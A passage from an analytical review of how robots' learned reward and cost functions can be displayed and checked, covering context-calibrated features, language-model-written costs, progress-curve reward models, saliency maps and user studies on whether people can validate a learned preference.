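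According to the abstract, the baselines also needed ten times as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. This comparison covers only the second stage of learning, not the earlier training queries. If both approaches use 100 training queries, and each new task then takes 5 preference queries with calibrated features and 50 without, the totals after one task are 105 and 150, a modest difference. After ten tasks they are 150 and 600. The method is therefore mainly useful to someone who will ask the robot to do many tasks in the same kitchen.

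The tests favour calibrated features in one respect, because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of three context-dependent features, which is exactly the form the method assumes. Real preferences may not fit that form. On the other hand, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave the baselines a more flexible way to turn their representation into a reward, and compared their own method with the best baseline in each case. I think the results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence of how well it would work for a particular person.

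### The stove that still mattered when it was off

Most of the learned pictures looked right. As the stove got hotter, the utensil sharper or the cup fuller, the matching feature showed a stronger contrast between near and far. With the stove off, the learned feature should have been light everywhere, but Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that it still varied with distance from the stove. The laptop feature had the same fault when the cup was empty.

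They attribute this to random sampling, which can leave important parts of the range without examples. Their formulas show why the error affected the cold stove in particular. The simulations drew the stove heat at random between 0 and 1, so a heat of exactly 0 practically never came up. The correct value also jumps at that point, from 1 directly above a cold stove to 0 directly above a barely warm one. A small network like this one tends to change its output smoothly, so it could learn the rule almost perfectly for every stove that is at all warm and still get the cold stove badly wrong. The formula for the laptop and the cup has the same kind of jump at zero. The formula for the block's height has no jump, because the value is 1 at every height for any block below about 18 per cent of the maximum weight, and the paper mentions no such fault for that feature.

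The accuracy scores in the table could hardly have revealed this problem, because the test states came from the same random pool as the training states, and both contained almost no cold stoves. A robot could score well and still make pointless detours around a stove that is off, and most stoves are off most of the time. The fault became visible because the program draws its pictures at fixed settings, beginning with zero. This is a good reason to look at the pictures even when the scores are good, and to make sure that a slider includes the ends of its range.

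The training states in the user study used a fixed set of heat levels, so they regularly included a cold stove and the fault did not appear. One participant's picture did have a dark patch over the cold stove. That patch could be a mistake for another user, but it was correct for this participant, who wanted the robot to stay away from the space directly above the stove even when it was off.

A different fault affected the laptop feature when the cup was full. The simulated user wanted the robot to carry a full cup as far from the laptop as possible, so the correct picture is dark nearly everywhere and light only at the outer edge of the cloud. Under the formula, the value stays at 0 until the hand reaches about 87 per cent of the maximum distance. The learned feature was low across most of the cloud and missed the light edge. Few random pairs contain a nearly full cup close to that edge,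 so the network had little chance to learn it. With this feature, a robot gains hardly anything by moving from a bad position to a good one, but the fault might be missed at a glance because the correct picture is also mostly dark.

Even where the picture is right overall, the order of the shades is more reliable than their exact values. The robot learns from comparisons of which of two states is better, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues note that these give little information about absolute values. Some learned features, such as the distance to the person, ranked states usefully but still differed noticeably from the true values. A user can reasonably conclude that the robot rates a lighter dot as better than a darker one, but not that a dot halfway up the scale is half as good as one at the top.

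### Context as a switch or as a change of weights

A simpler approach uses context to turn features on or off. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) study problems where a model should rely on different features in different contexts. Experts mark which features matter in a small fraction of the training data, and a predictor learns from these examples which features matter for a new input. One of their tests was predicting how traffic moves.

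A switch would be easy to display as a list of the active features. It would also suit the cold stove, which the calibrated feature got wrong, because a feature that is off cannot cause detours. It works less well when a feature should count only partly. For the half-weight block, the correct values at low, medium and full height are 1, 0.825 and 0.375. Switching the height feature off would make the robot treat all three heights as equally good, while switching it on as for the heaviest block would give values of 1, 0.45 and 0, which is far too strict.

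Context can also change the weights without changing the features. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a program combines information about the surroundings with stored rules from the user to produce a weight for each objective. These weights then guide a navigation program that has already learned to handle many different trade-offs. A user could read the list of weights for each context without a picture of the room. But a new weight only makes a feature count more or less everywhere, so it cannot set a lower height limit for a heavier block.

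Calibrated features are more flexible than either, but they require more teaching. Each network must learn from the answers which of the 23 numbers in the state to ignore, for example that the angle of the wrist has nothing to do with the heat of the stove. Some of the same researchers later addressed this difficulty in learning from demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2026) argue that a demonstration shows a robot how to do a task but not what matters about it, so the robot may rely on irrelevant details. They use the person's own words to tell the robot which parts of the state to attend to.

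## How can a cost without named features be inspected?

The displays described so far rely on features that an engineer has named, such as the distance to the stove. Many recent robots instead get their reward from a neural network that takes camera images as input, so there is no stove distance to plot. The network in *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) takes two 512-by-512-pixel images and a sentence describing the goal, and returns one number. The two images contain about 1.6 million numbers, compared with the 23 that described the kitchen table in the MIT study.

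A cloud of coloured dots is still possible in principle, but every dot needs its own images, because moving the arm changes what the cameras record. A program can render these images in simulation, but on a real table the arm would have to travel to every position. At five seconds each, 8,000 positions would take about 11 hours, and the robot would have to hold the coffee over the laptop to measure the cost of doing so.

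Some of the context may not be visible. Krack and colleagues point out that their model must give identical images the same reward, even if the scenes differ in a way that matters. An electric hob, for example, can look the same hot and cold, in which case varying its heat cannot change the reward.

A few networks output a map of rewards. The network in *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (2025) predicts the reward for grasping at each pixel of a 224 by 224 image, which gives 50,176 values at once. Rotating the image gives 16 such maps, one for each grasp angle. This works because each grasp corresponds to a point in the image. It wouldn't work for a cup in mid-air above a laptop, because the same pixel could stand for a cup 5 cm or 50 cm above the laptop.

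### Costs that a language model writes down

Another approach is to have a language model write the cost as a program, so that people can read the code and a computer can draw its values. In *VoxPoser*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 instructions such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". The model wrote Python code that called an object detector to locate the handle and the vase, then filled a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells with values. Higher values are better in this map, so they were high at the handle and low around the vase. To get a cost, the planner adds an attraction map and an avoidance map, with weights of 2 and 1, and reverses the sign of the sum.

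Drawing this map is simpler than drawing a neural network's cost. The cells contain the same numbers the planner uses, so no solver has to choose an arm pose for each dot, and there are no gaps between samples. But the map covers only positions. Separate maps set the hand's rotation and speed, so a user who looks only at the cost map could miss a mistake in how the robot will tilt a cup.

The picture can also reveal errors that the code does not. VoxPoser succeeded in 88 per cent of real-world trials without disturbances, and Huang and colleagues attribute most real-world errors to perception. If the detector puts the vase in the wrong place, the code for avoiding it will still look correct, but a picture drawn over the scene would show the low values beside the vase instead of around it.

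Nobody taught this robot a preference. The language model guessed what people want from general knowledge, and the user has to check that guess. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, make the guess easier to read. For each pair of objects, such as a cup of water and a laptop, a large pretrained model supplies six weights, one for each direction from the laptop, and a distance over which the risk fades. The risk at a given place is

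risk = φ(A × w) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where w is the weight for that direction, d is the length of the shortest unobstructed path to the laptop, A is the straight-line distance divided by d, and σ is the fading distance. For most values, φ simply multiplies by 50. With w = 0.9 and σ = 20 cm, a cup 20 cm above the laptop has a risk of about 27. If a shelf lies between them and the shortest way around it is 60 cm, the risk falls to about 0.17. In a picture, the user would see the laptop's risk stop at the shelf.

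The colours are harder to choose, because φ rises extremely steeply near 1 so that the robot treats some places as almost forbidden. A weight of 0.95 gives about 83 before fading, and 0.99 gives about 134,000. On a colour scale that runs up to 134,000, a risk of 27 would look harmless.

Lee and colleagues also coloured the objects in a camera image using the same kind of weights. The colours showed which visible surfaces were hazardous, but not how far the hazard extended into the air where the robot moves. Even a three-dimensional map with one colour per place cannot fully show the cost in Ling, Owalekar and colleagues' *IMPACT* (2025), where the cost of touching an object depends on the direction in which the robot pushes it.

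*GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) expresses the cost in words before turning it into code. For cutting a carrot, one constraint is that the centre of the knife should be 10 cm directly above the centre of the carrot. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, writes such constraints and then a cost function for each. The function takes the three-dimensional points that make up the knife and the carrot and returns 0 if the constraint holds, or a higher number the more the robot violates it.

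The user's screen shows the constraints, the code, the object parts the program has identified and the planned path. In one demonstration, the robot planned to lift a banana 20 cm above a wooden tray. The user typed "the height is too large", and the program changed the height to 10 cm and replanned. In another, the banana slipped from the gripper. The user uploaded a video of the failure, and the program added a constraint to grasp the banana near its centre. These demonstrations show that such edits are possible, but not how reliably they work for ordinary users.

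A list of constraints is easy to compare with a stated preference. For example, a user who cares about the laptop can look for a line that mentions it. This check matters because Tang and colleagues report that the model sometimes leaves out a constraint the task needs. But a correctly worded constraint can still lead to a wrong movement if the program has marked the wrong part of the carrot, so the user also needs to see the marked parts.

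The readable part may not be the whole cost either. In Lu, Nguyen and colleagues' *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a vision-language model writes each cost as a program, using a library of twelve named terms such as "object_held". To carry an eraser, it combined terms for the eraser's position above a box, its alignment, the gripper's closing and the grip itself. But at every stage the controller also adds standard penalties that the program does not list, such as those for fast joint movement and large contact forces. Several of the terms describe contact, which a map of hand positions cannot show. The model revises the program after watching simulated attempts, without a user, and the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of simulated tests after at most two rounds of feedback. This is good evidence that the costs get tasks done, but not that they match anyone's preferences, which the tests did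 not measure.

### What a curve of reward over time shows

Other reward models are general-purpose networks that score videos of robots. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one, Robometer, on over a million recorded movements from 21 kinds of robot body (*ROBOMETER*, 2026). It takes a video and a written description of the task. For each frame, it estimates the robot's progress from 0 to 1 and whether the robot has succeeded. Plotting progress against time gives a curve on which higher is better.

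Knowing how the model was trained makes the curve easier to interpret. For a successful demonstration, the correct progress score is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. Liang and colleagues also trained the model to pick the better of two videos, which let it learn from failures, and to give falling scores to parts of successful videos played backwards.

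*Robometer* plots the curves for a failed, a partly successful and a successful attempt to put a marker in a pen holder. In the partly successful attempt, the curve rose as the robot approached the holder and fell sharply when the robot dropped the marker. A rival model from *RoboReward* (2026) kept giving high scores after the drop. On videos from scenes outside the training data, Robometer's final scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, compared with 0.50 for the best rival. If there were no ties, Robometer would have ordered 82 per cent of pairs correctly, and the best rival 75 per cent.

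So the curve can help a user find the moment when a movement went wrong, but it is much less useful for checking whether the robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop. If the arm took the detour around the laptop, no frame of the video shows the cup above it, and the curve has no value for that position. The user could also record the direct route, but because both routes complete the task, both would get training scores that rise steadily from 0 to 1, with no preference for the detour.

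A progress score does not measure the cost of the states a robot passes through. Liang and colleagues note that they did not train Robometer to recognise safety-critical states, and they suggest adding a separate output for this. Robometer also has no access to contact forces, so its score may stay high while a grip is failing, until the object visibly slips.

A good curve on a successful run is also weak evidence about other movements. Krack and colleagues argue that rewards learned from demonstrations are undefined in states the demonstrations never covered. They trained their own model on random movements as well, using rewards calculated from formulas. Its scores still matched the order of the true rewards much better on expert runs than on random ones, partly because the true rewards vary so little in random runs.

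One of Krack and colleagues' curves shows how a demonstration can mislead a reward model. In a closing task that the model had not trained on, an expert program first moved the hand away and then came back to finish. The predicted reward fell during the retreat and peaked at the end. Krack and colleagues note that a model trained on this expert would reward the robot for retreating first. If that model learned progress from elapsed time, its curve for the same run would rise smoothly and give a user no reason to suspect a problem.

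The plotted curve may also differ from the reward that the robot uses. *Dream2Reward* (2026) smooths its plotted curves with a moving average (coefficient 0.35) but trains robots on the unsmoothed values. A one-frame dip therefore appears at 35 or 65 per cent of its true depth, depending on whether the coefficient applies to the new value or the old average.

Some models output text alongside the reward curve. The one in *DenseReward* (2026) outputs a label such as "collision" or "fall" when the reward has just dropped. *RoboReward* reports what Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, wrote when asked to describe videos it had scored wrongly. For example, it had given 2 out of 5 to a robot that successfully opened a drawer. A description can reveal that the model misperceived the scene, but even an accurate one does not prove that the score was based on the details it mentions.

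### Changing the image to see what matters

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which a model's output is most sensitive. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied such maps to learned rewards and believed they were the first to do so. A gradient map shows how quickly the reward changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. To make an occlusion map, a program blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Michaud and colleagues also tested particular guesses about the reward with counterfactual inputs, which are images altered by hand.

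Their simplest test was a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a goal in one of two corners. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward took two images, from before and after each step. A correct rule needs both, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. But the gradient was large almost exclusively in the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was simply checking whether a goal was visible there, and giving 1 if it was not. They tested this with three altered scenes:

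| Altered scene | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | negative |

The guess was essentially right, although the last row shows that the network had learned to subtract reward for visible goals. On ordinary runs, which always had exactly one goal, this rule gave almost the same rewards as the correct one.

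They found another shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The occlusion map was brightest over the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a reward. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the map was brightest around the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier but left the Breakout reward unchanged, as expected from the maps.

The maps did not predict how agents would behave. In a grid with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were wrong, but they still made reaching a goal the best option, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest with the display removed, an agent trained on the noisy learned reward scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712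 and 1,746. Removing the display, the part of the image the learned reward had depended on most, therefore did not make that reward worse relative to the true one. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods flag many changes that don't matter, and warn that they can also miss real problems and give "a false sense of security".

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already objected to how researchers use saliency maps. They studied agents' choices of action, not learned rewards. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on such maps, and only three had more direct experimental support. They then tested some popular interpretations. In Breakout, a map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they mirrored the bricks, the bright area did not follow the gap. In Amidar, another Atari game,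 they altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent played worse, to differing degrees, but the maps barely changed.

They conclude that a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish it, and the same is true for rewards. In the grid, the map showed that the second image mattered, but a sensible rule and a reversed one could both have produced that map. Only the altered scenes distinguished them. Likewise, a bright patch over a stove would fit a robot that avoids hot stoves, one that avoids all stoves or one that reacts to shiny metal. To distinguish them, someone would have to change the heat, move the stove or replace it with another shiny object. It is harder to change only one thing in a photograph than with the context slider, because a gas flame also changes the light on everything around it.

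Saliency studies of image-based robot rewards seem very rare in the 2025 and 2026 literature. Researchers focus more on whether irrelevant changes disturb the score. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) criticises models trained on large robot datasets for misjudging scenes that look different but mean the same thing. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their reward, designed to ignore details such as camera shifts, lighting and background objects, stays stable when these vary. This is useful, but a reward that ignored the stove completely could pass the same test. A user who cares about the stove also needs to see the score change when the stove is hot.

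## Can people tell from the display whether the robot learned their preference?

The twelve participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study rated most of the learned pictures highly. The strength of this evidence depends on what the participants were comparing, and no later study appears to have repeated the test with a map of a learned cost.

### From a written sentence to four pictures

Seven women and five men took part, with an average age of 29, and each received $25 for a session of 70 to 90 minutes. They first practised with a cup and a laptop, answering 50 questions and inspecting three models. They then completed two main rounds, teaching the robot how the heat of the stove should affect the hand's distance from it in one, and how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the hand's distance from the person in the other. Half started with the stove and half with the person.

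At the start of each round, participants wrote down what they wanted, and the instructions named the circumstance to think about, such as stove heat. Everyone then answered contextual feature queries about the same 100 pairs of states in both rounds. While the participant took a break of a minute or two, a laptop trained one network on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100.

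The participant then inspected four models, labelled only "Relationship 1" to "Relationship 4". The order varied between participants, so they could not tell from the number how much training a model had received. Three were the trained networks. The fourth, listed in the results under "0 queries", was the base feature (the plain distance before any calibration), not a network with random settings. Its picture was quite sensible, dark near the stove and light far away, but it looked the same whether the stove was hot or cold.

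Participants could switch between models and drag the slider through four contexts. The researchers suggested following one model through all the contexts, and comparing all four models in a single context. Participants could not change anything in the display. They used it to rate each model on four statements, each on a seven-point scale:

- The robot accurately perceives their preferences.
- The robot does not understand how they want the task done.
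- What it learned is responsive to their input.
- What it learned matches how they expect it to behave in different contexts.

The four ratings add up to a score between 4 and 28, and a higher score means a better match (the negative statement presumably counts in reverse). Participants also ranked the models from 1 (best) to 4.

### How people rated the models

| Model | Rating: stove | Rating: person | Rating: both | Mean rank: stove | Mean rank: person | Mean rank: both |
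|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base feature | 13.67 | 10.92 | 12.29 | 3.08 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| 25 answers | 18.25 | 20.50 | 19.38 | 3.08 | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| 50 answers | 22.58 | 22.00 | 22.29 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| 100 answers | 22.58 | 22.83 | 22.71 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.79 |

On average, participants rated the base feature about 3.1 out of 7 per statement and the model with all their answers about 5.7. The differences between models were far larger than would be likely by chance (F(3,33) = 19.49, p < 0.001). Whether the feature concerned the stove or the person made no detectable difference.

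In pairwise tests, all three trained models scored significantly higher than the base feature, and the 50-answer model scored significantly higher than the 25-answer model. No other pair differed significantly. The gap between 25 and 100 answers was larger than the gap between 25 and 50 (3.3 points against 2.9), but significance also depends on how consistent the difference is across participants. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore describe their hypothesis, that more answers produce a better match, as partly supported.

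The ratings levelled off after 50 answers, but they can't show whether the models had stopped improving or kept improving in ways that people couldn't see in the picture. With simulated users, the learned features generally stabilised at around 100 answers, which gives some reason to suspect that the models were still improving. But the simulated contexts varied continuously, whereas the participants taught only a few fixed levels, which may take fewer answers to learn.

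The rankings are less consistent than the averages suggest. For the stove, the base feature and the 25-answer model had the same average rank, 3.08. Readers can work out some of the individual rankings from the published means and standard deviations, because in several cases only one combination of twelve ranks fits both numbers. For the distance to the person, nine participants must have ranked the base feature last, while one ranked it third, one second and one first. Six ranked the 100-answer model first, five second and one third.

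For the stove, seven of the twelve participants ranked the base feature last, one ranked it third, two ranked it second and two ranked it first. Only four or five ranked the 100-answer model first. Across both features, the model with the most training was ranked first in 10 or 11 of 24 rankings. That is more than the six expected from random choice, but participants more often preferred a model trained on fewer of their answers, or on none.

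They weren't necessarily wrong. More answers usually help, but a particular network trained on 50 answers may match someone's preference better than one trained on 100. For some people, even the base feature may have been a reasonable choice.

### What the participants wanted

The written statements show why. A single reviewer grouped them by how specific they were. For the distance to the person, six of the twelve participants gave much the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are about equally sharp, and the remaining four each had their own version. One of these four wrote, "The spoon and spatula should be fine wherever", but wanted the fork and knife kept outside a certain range. Another wanted a personal space that no utensil should enter, with a larger space for sharper utensils.

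Seven participants shared the general rule that the hand should stay further from the stove as the heat increases. The other five each had a different preference. One wanted the robot at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on at all. Another wanted the hand to stay out of a circle around the stove and didn't care where it went outside the circle.

The participant who wanted the circle did not mention heat. Another wanted the robot not to be "close" to the stove, meaning roughly where it would feel the heat. For someone who wants a fixed distance, a picture that stays the same as the slider moves is close to correct. Two participants described something like a fixed distance, and two ranked the base feature first for the stove. The published results do not show whether these were the same two people, and it is hard to score someone's judgement without knowing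 the right answer for that person.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that robots need personal teaching as well as general defaults. The evidence supports this, although the count of different preferences is rough. "Hotter means further" doesn't specify whether a hot stove calls for a distance of 20 centimetres or 60, so people who wrote the same sentence may have wanted different behaviour. The prompt also specified which circumstance to consider, which probably made the answers more alike. One of the seven "general" stove preferences distinguishes between being directly over the stove and being near it, so a stricter reviewer might have counted more variants.

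A vague statement like "hotter means further" is also easy to satisfy, because almost any picture in which the dark region grows with the heat fits it, even if the region is far too small. The person who asked for a distance of half a countertop can check the picture much more strictly.

Participants could not use the display to check every preference they stated. One wanted the hand to stay further from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". The stove's slider changed only the heat, so the participant could see how the robot would treat the stove with one kind of utensil, but not whether it had learned the exception. A rating based only on these pictures would have covered half of what they had asked for.

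### What else could explain the ratings

Participants could easily spot the base feature by moving the slider, because its picture did not change. They had just written a sentence about how circumstances should matter and answered 100 questions on the subject. Two of the four statements are almost directly about this, since they mention responsiveness to input and behaviour in different contexts. Participants could therefore reject the base feature without closely comparing any picture with their own preference.

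The clearest statistical result, the gap between the base feature and the trained models, is therefore good evidence that people can use the display to see whether a robot takes the context into account. This ability is useful, but the result doesn't show that people could distinguish their own preference from somebody else's.

The difference between 25 and 50 answers is more informative, because both of these models change with the context. But participants may have noticed that the picture from 25 answers was patchier or went against common sense. About half of them wanted what common sense suggests anyway, so they would give the same rating whether they were judging if the picture matched their preference or if the robot seemed sensible.

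Some of the published pictures suggest that the models captured personal differences, such as one participant's wish to avoid even a cold stove. However, the researchers selected these examples, and the pictures don't show what participants noticed. A network could capture a participant's preference perfectly even if that participant judged it only by whether the colours moved.

The ratings are also impressions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explanations for an AI's decisions, reports correlations of at most 0.24 between how people rated the explanations and how well they could predict the decisions. Participants in the robot study never had to predict anything, and no robot acted on the models they had rated. They also judged only models learned from their own answers, which were still fresh in their minds, and had no other way of checking a model to compare with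 the display.

For these reasons, I would not go as far as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, who write that people can "teach and validate" calibrated features in this way. The study reasonably supports the claim about teaching. Validation would mean that people accept good models and reject bad ones, but the researchers did not deliberately include a bad model that looked plausible.

### Later studies with a known answer

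Several other studies have a right answer to compare the learned preference against, though none asks people to inspect a cost map. The simplest method is to assign the preference. *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of choosing comparison questions, told participants what the robot should care about. For example, it could drive across grass, but doing so might use more energy. The researchers could then measure how closely the learned reward matched the assigned one. Assigning preferences makes scoring easy but removes the personal variety that made the MIT study interesting.

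In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) gave 101 people a picture of the correct place for a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants taught a simulated robot by building a better and a worse arrangement. They took turns with a simulated second teacher, who was behind a screen, so participants didn't know everything the robot had learned. In two of the three conditions analysed, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing what it had learned, also as a pair of arrangements. For example, it might show that it had learned to put the cup to the right of the plate, leaving the participant to teach that the cup also belongs behind the plate.

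In one condition, the program chose the pair that best summarised what the robot believed. In the other, it estimated what the participant thought the robot knew and chose the pair that would best correct this estimate. The corrective pairs led to a learned reward closer to the true one than either no pairs or summaries did. The effects were small, with standardised differences of 0.30 compared with no pairs and 0.24 compared with summaries. If individual differences follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.30 means that about 62 per cent of people would do better with the corrective pairs than with none. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from participants' own teaching, the corrective pairs still did better than no pairs, but not better than the summaries.

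A cloud of dots is more like a summary. It shows what the robot has learned regardless of what the user already believes, so the user has to find any discrepancies between the two. The experiment gives some reason to think that a display should also draw attention to places where the robot's knowledge is likely to surprise its teacher. But it measured what the robot learned, not whether people understood the pairs. Participants had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." each time, and scoring those sentences would be a good way to measure understanding directly.

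In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) used a test that would work well for evaluating an inspection display. Thirty people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards and had to end the session when they believed it had learned the rule. They earned a one-dollar bonus for stopping at the right moment, and the bonus shrank the longer they continued past it. The program tracked whether the agent had learned the rule, so the researchers could count how often people tried to stop too early.

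One version of the agent addressed mistaken beliefs that its teacher seemed to have about it. People chose more informative cards when teaching this version and rated its feedback as more useful, but they were not significantly more confident that they understood what it knew. Confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which version helped people teach. People also made somewhat fewer premature attempts to stop with this version, though this difference could easily be due to chance. In the slider study, everyone answered exactly 100 questions, so nobody had to decide whether the robot had learned enough.

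The MIT group also ran a study in which the researchers knew exactly what the robot was missing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues told twelve people the four features that a real robot arm should take into account while carrying a mug. The robot had received too little teaching on one of them, which was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to a laptop in the other. When participants watched the arm move and then gave new demonstrations, they often reported concentrating on the wrong feature. They often missed the fault even with only four features to consider, so one cannot assume that people will find a fault whenever the evidence is visible.

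Even specialists can misjudge which of two reward functions is better. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. The researchers had trained agents on each function and knew which produced better behaviour. Participants could watch videos of 12 runs, ranked by a supposed expert. With the videos and the functions alone, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. Only asking participants how well they understood the functions could not have measured this difference.

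### What a harder test would look like

A few changes would make the slider study a much stronger test. Everyone answered the same 100 pairs, so the researchers could have trained a model on one participant's answers and shown it to another. Someone who wants the robot to avoid even a cold stove should reject the model of someone who doesn't care, and vice versa. The two participants' answers would have to really differ, since people with the same preference should accept each other's models.

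The researchers could also include a placebo, a picture that isn't based on anyone's teaching. They could write a formula for "hotter means further", draw it with the same dots and slider, and mix it in with the others. A placebo would be useful because people in the *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) study reported satisfaction with explanations that had no useful content. If participants rated the formula as highly as their own models, the ratings would mostly reflect how plausible a picture looks. Participants with ordinary preferences might be right to like the formula, so the informative ratings would be those of people with unusual preferences.

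The researchers could also damage a good model on purpose, for example by reversing the participant's answers for the hottest setting, and ask the participant whether anything is wrong and where. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) similarly tests whether people can identify the regions where a model performs poorly. Participants need to mark the region because someone who suspects every model will catch every damaged one without being able to tell what is wrong.

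A study needs to count false alarms for the same reason. Suppose people flag 80 per cent of faulty models and 30 per cent of good ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Out of 100 models, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 good ones, so only 23 per cent of the flags would be correct. The existing study provides neither flagging rate.

It would also help to give the display and the teacher's written sentence to people who had not taught the robot, and ask them whether the two agree. This would show how much teachers' judgements depend on the picture and how much on remembering their own answers.

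Such a study would need more people. If nine out of twelve participants found a planted fault, the true rate could plausibly be from 43 to 95 per cent. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way would take roughly 70 participants. At 70 to 90 minutes each, that is a lot of laboratory time, but it would be readily feasible online.

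## Does a picture explain a cost better than numbers, words or watching the robot?

No published experiment seems to have shown some people a spatial map of a robot's learned cost and others the weights, a verbal description or a rollout, in which the robot acts according to its current cost function. But researchers have compared several of the alternatives with each other, and one experiment compared different maps.

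### Explaining the cost or the behaviour

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah consider a robot that is still learning what a person wants. The person could teach it faster if they knew what it had misunderstood. Sanneman and Shah divide explanations into those that describe the features and weights of the reward function and those that show the behaviour it produces.

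For the coffee-carrying robot with a laptop weight of 2 and a length weight of 1, an explanation by features might be that closeness to the laptop counts twice as much as path length. An explanation by behaviour would show the arm taking the detour, route A. Someone who knows only the weights still needs the feature totals of both routes to work out which one the robot will take. The weights can't be worked out from the detour alone, because many different weights lead to the same route.

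A cost map falls between the two groups. It describes the cost rather than a movement, but it ties the values to places, as a movement does. A map of a single feature, as in the slider study, also leaves out the weights.

### Four measures of understanding

Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to measure how well a person has understood a reward function:

- The person describes in their own words what the robot cares about.
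- The person chooses the features that matter.
- The person predicts which movements the robot would prefer.
- The person demonstrates the movement that the robot would consider best.

The last of these has a simple score. In the form used by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, it is

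score = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

where each R is the total reward of a movement under the robot's reward function. The three movements are the best possible one, the one the person demonstrates and the worst possible one. With the weights (2, 1), route A has a reward of −1.6 and route B has −2.2. If the worst possible movement has a reward of −4.6, a person who demonstrates route B scores 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8.

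The score depends heavily on how bad the worst movement is. If the arm could circle over the laptop until the reward fell to −61.6, the same mistake would score 0.99. Someone can also get a perfect score with an inaccurate idea of the weights. A person who believes the laptop weight is 50 will still demonstrate route A and score 1.

The 2023 paper combines this score with a test of whether people can rank the features by importance. It breaks each ranking into pairs, then divides the number of pairs that the person's and the robot's rankings share by the number of distinct pairs that appear in either. Suppose the true order is laptop, stove, height, and the person swaps the last two. The rankings share two pairs (laptop above stove and laptop above height) but order stove and height differently, so there are four distinct pairs in total. The ranking score is 2/4 = 0.5, half the score for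 a perfect ranking.

Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports an experiment to validate four measures of how well a person's reward function agrees with a robot's. A statistical analysis of the scores found two components, one for agreement on features and weights and one for agreement on behaviour. A fair comparison of pictures with other explanations would therefore have to measure both. A list of weights almost gives people the answer to a ranking test, and a rollout may show them the best movement if the test uses a similar scene.

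### Numbers help, but they are tiring

Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. More features meant a higher mental workload and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload.

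Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than every other method except direct information. For reward functions with many features, they were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. For example, a kitchen robot might have separate weights for a laptop, a phone and a tablet, which an abstraction could combine into one weight for "electronics". One weight is easier to remember, but it would hide the fault if the robot had learned to protect the laptop and ignore the phone.

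Sanneman's thesis covers further experiments that varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots they dealt with. Together, these also suggested a trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions again looked promising, but the right grouping depended on the task and the person.

These results only partly support a common argument for showing behaviour instead of numbers. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, writes that people find numerical rewards overwhelming and unintuitive when the robot's behaviour is complex, and cites a 2014 neurobiology review for this. Sanneman and Shah did find a higher workload when participants got the reward information directly, but those participants still understood the reward well. The extra effort may be acceptable for someone with a few minutes to check a robot, but it would be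 a bigger problem for someone who is cooking at the same time.

### Bars and saliency maps

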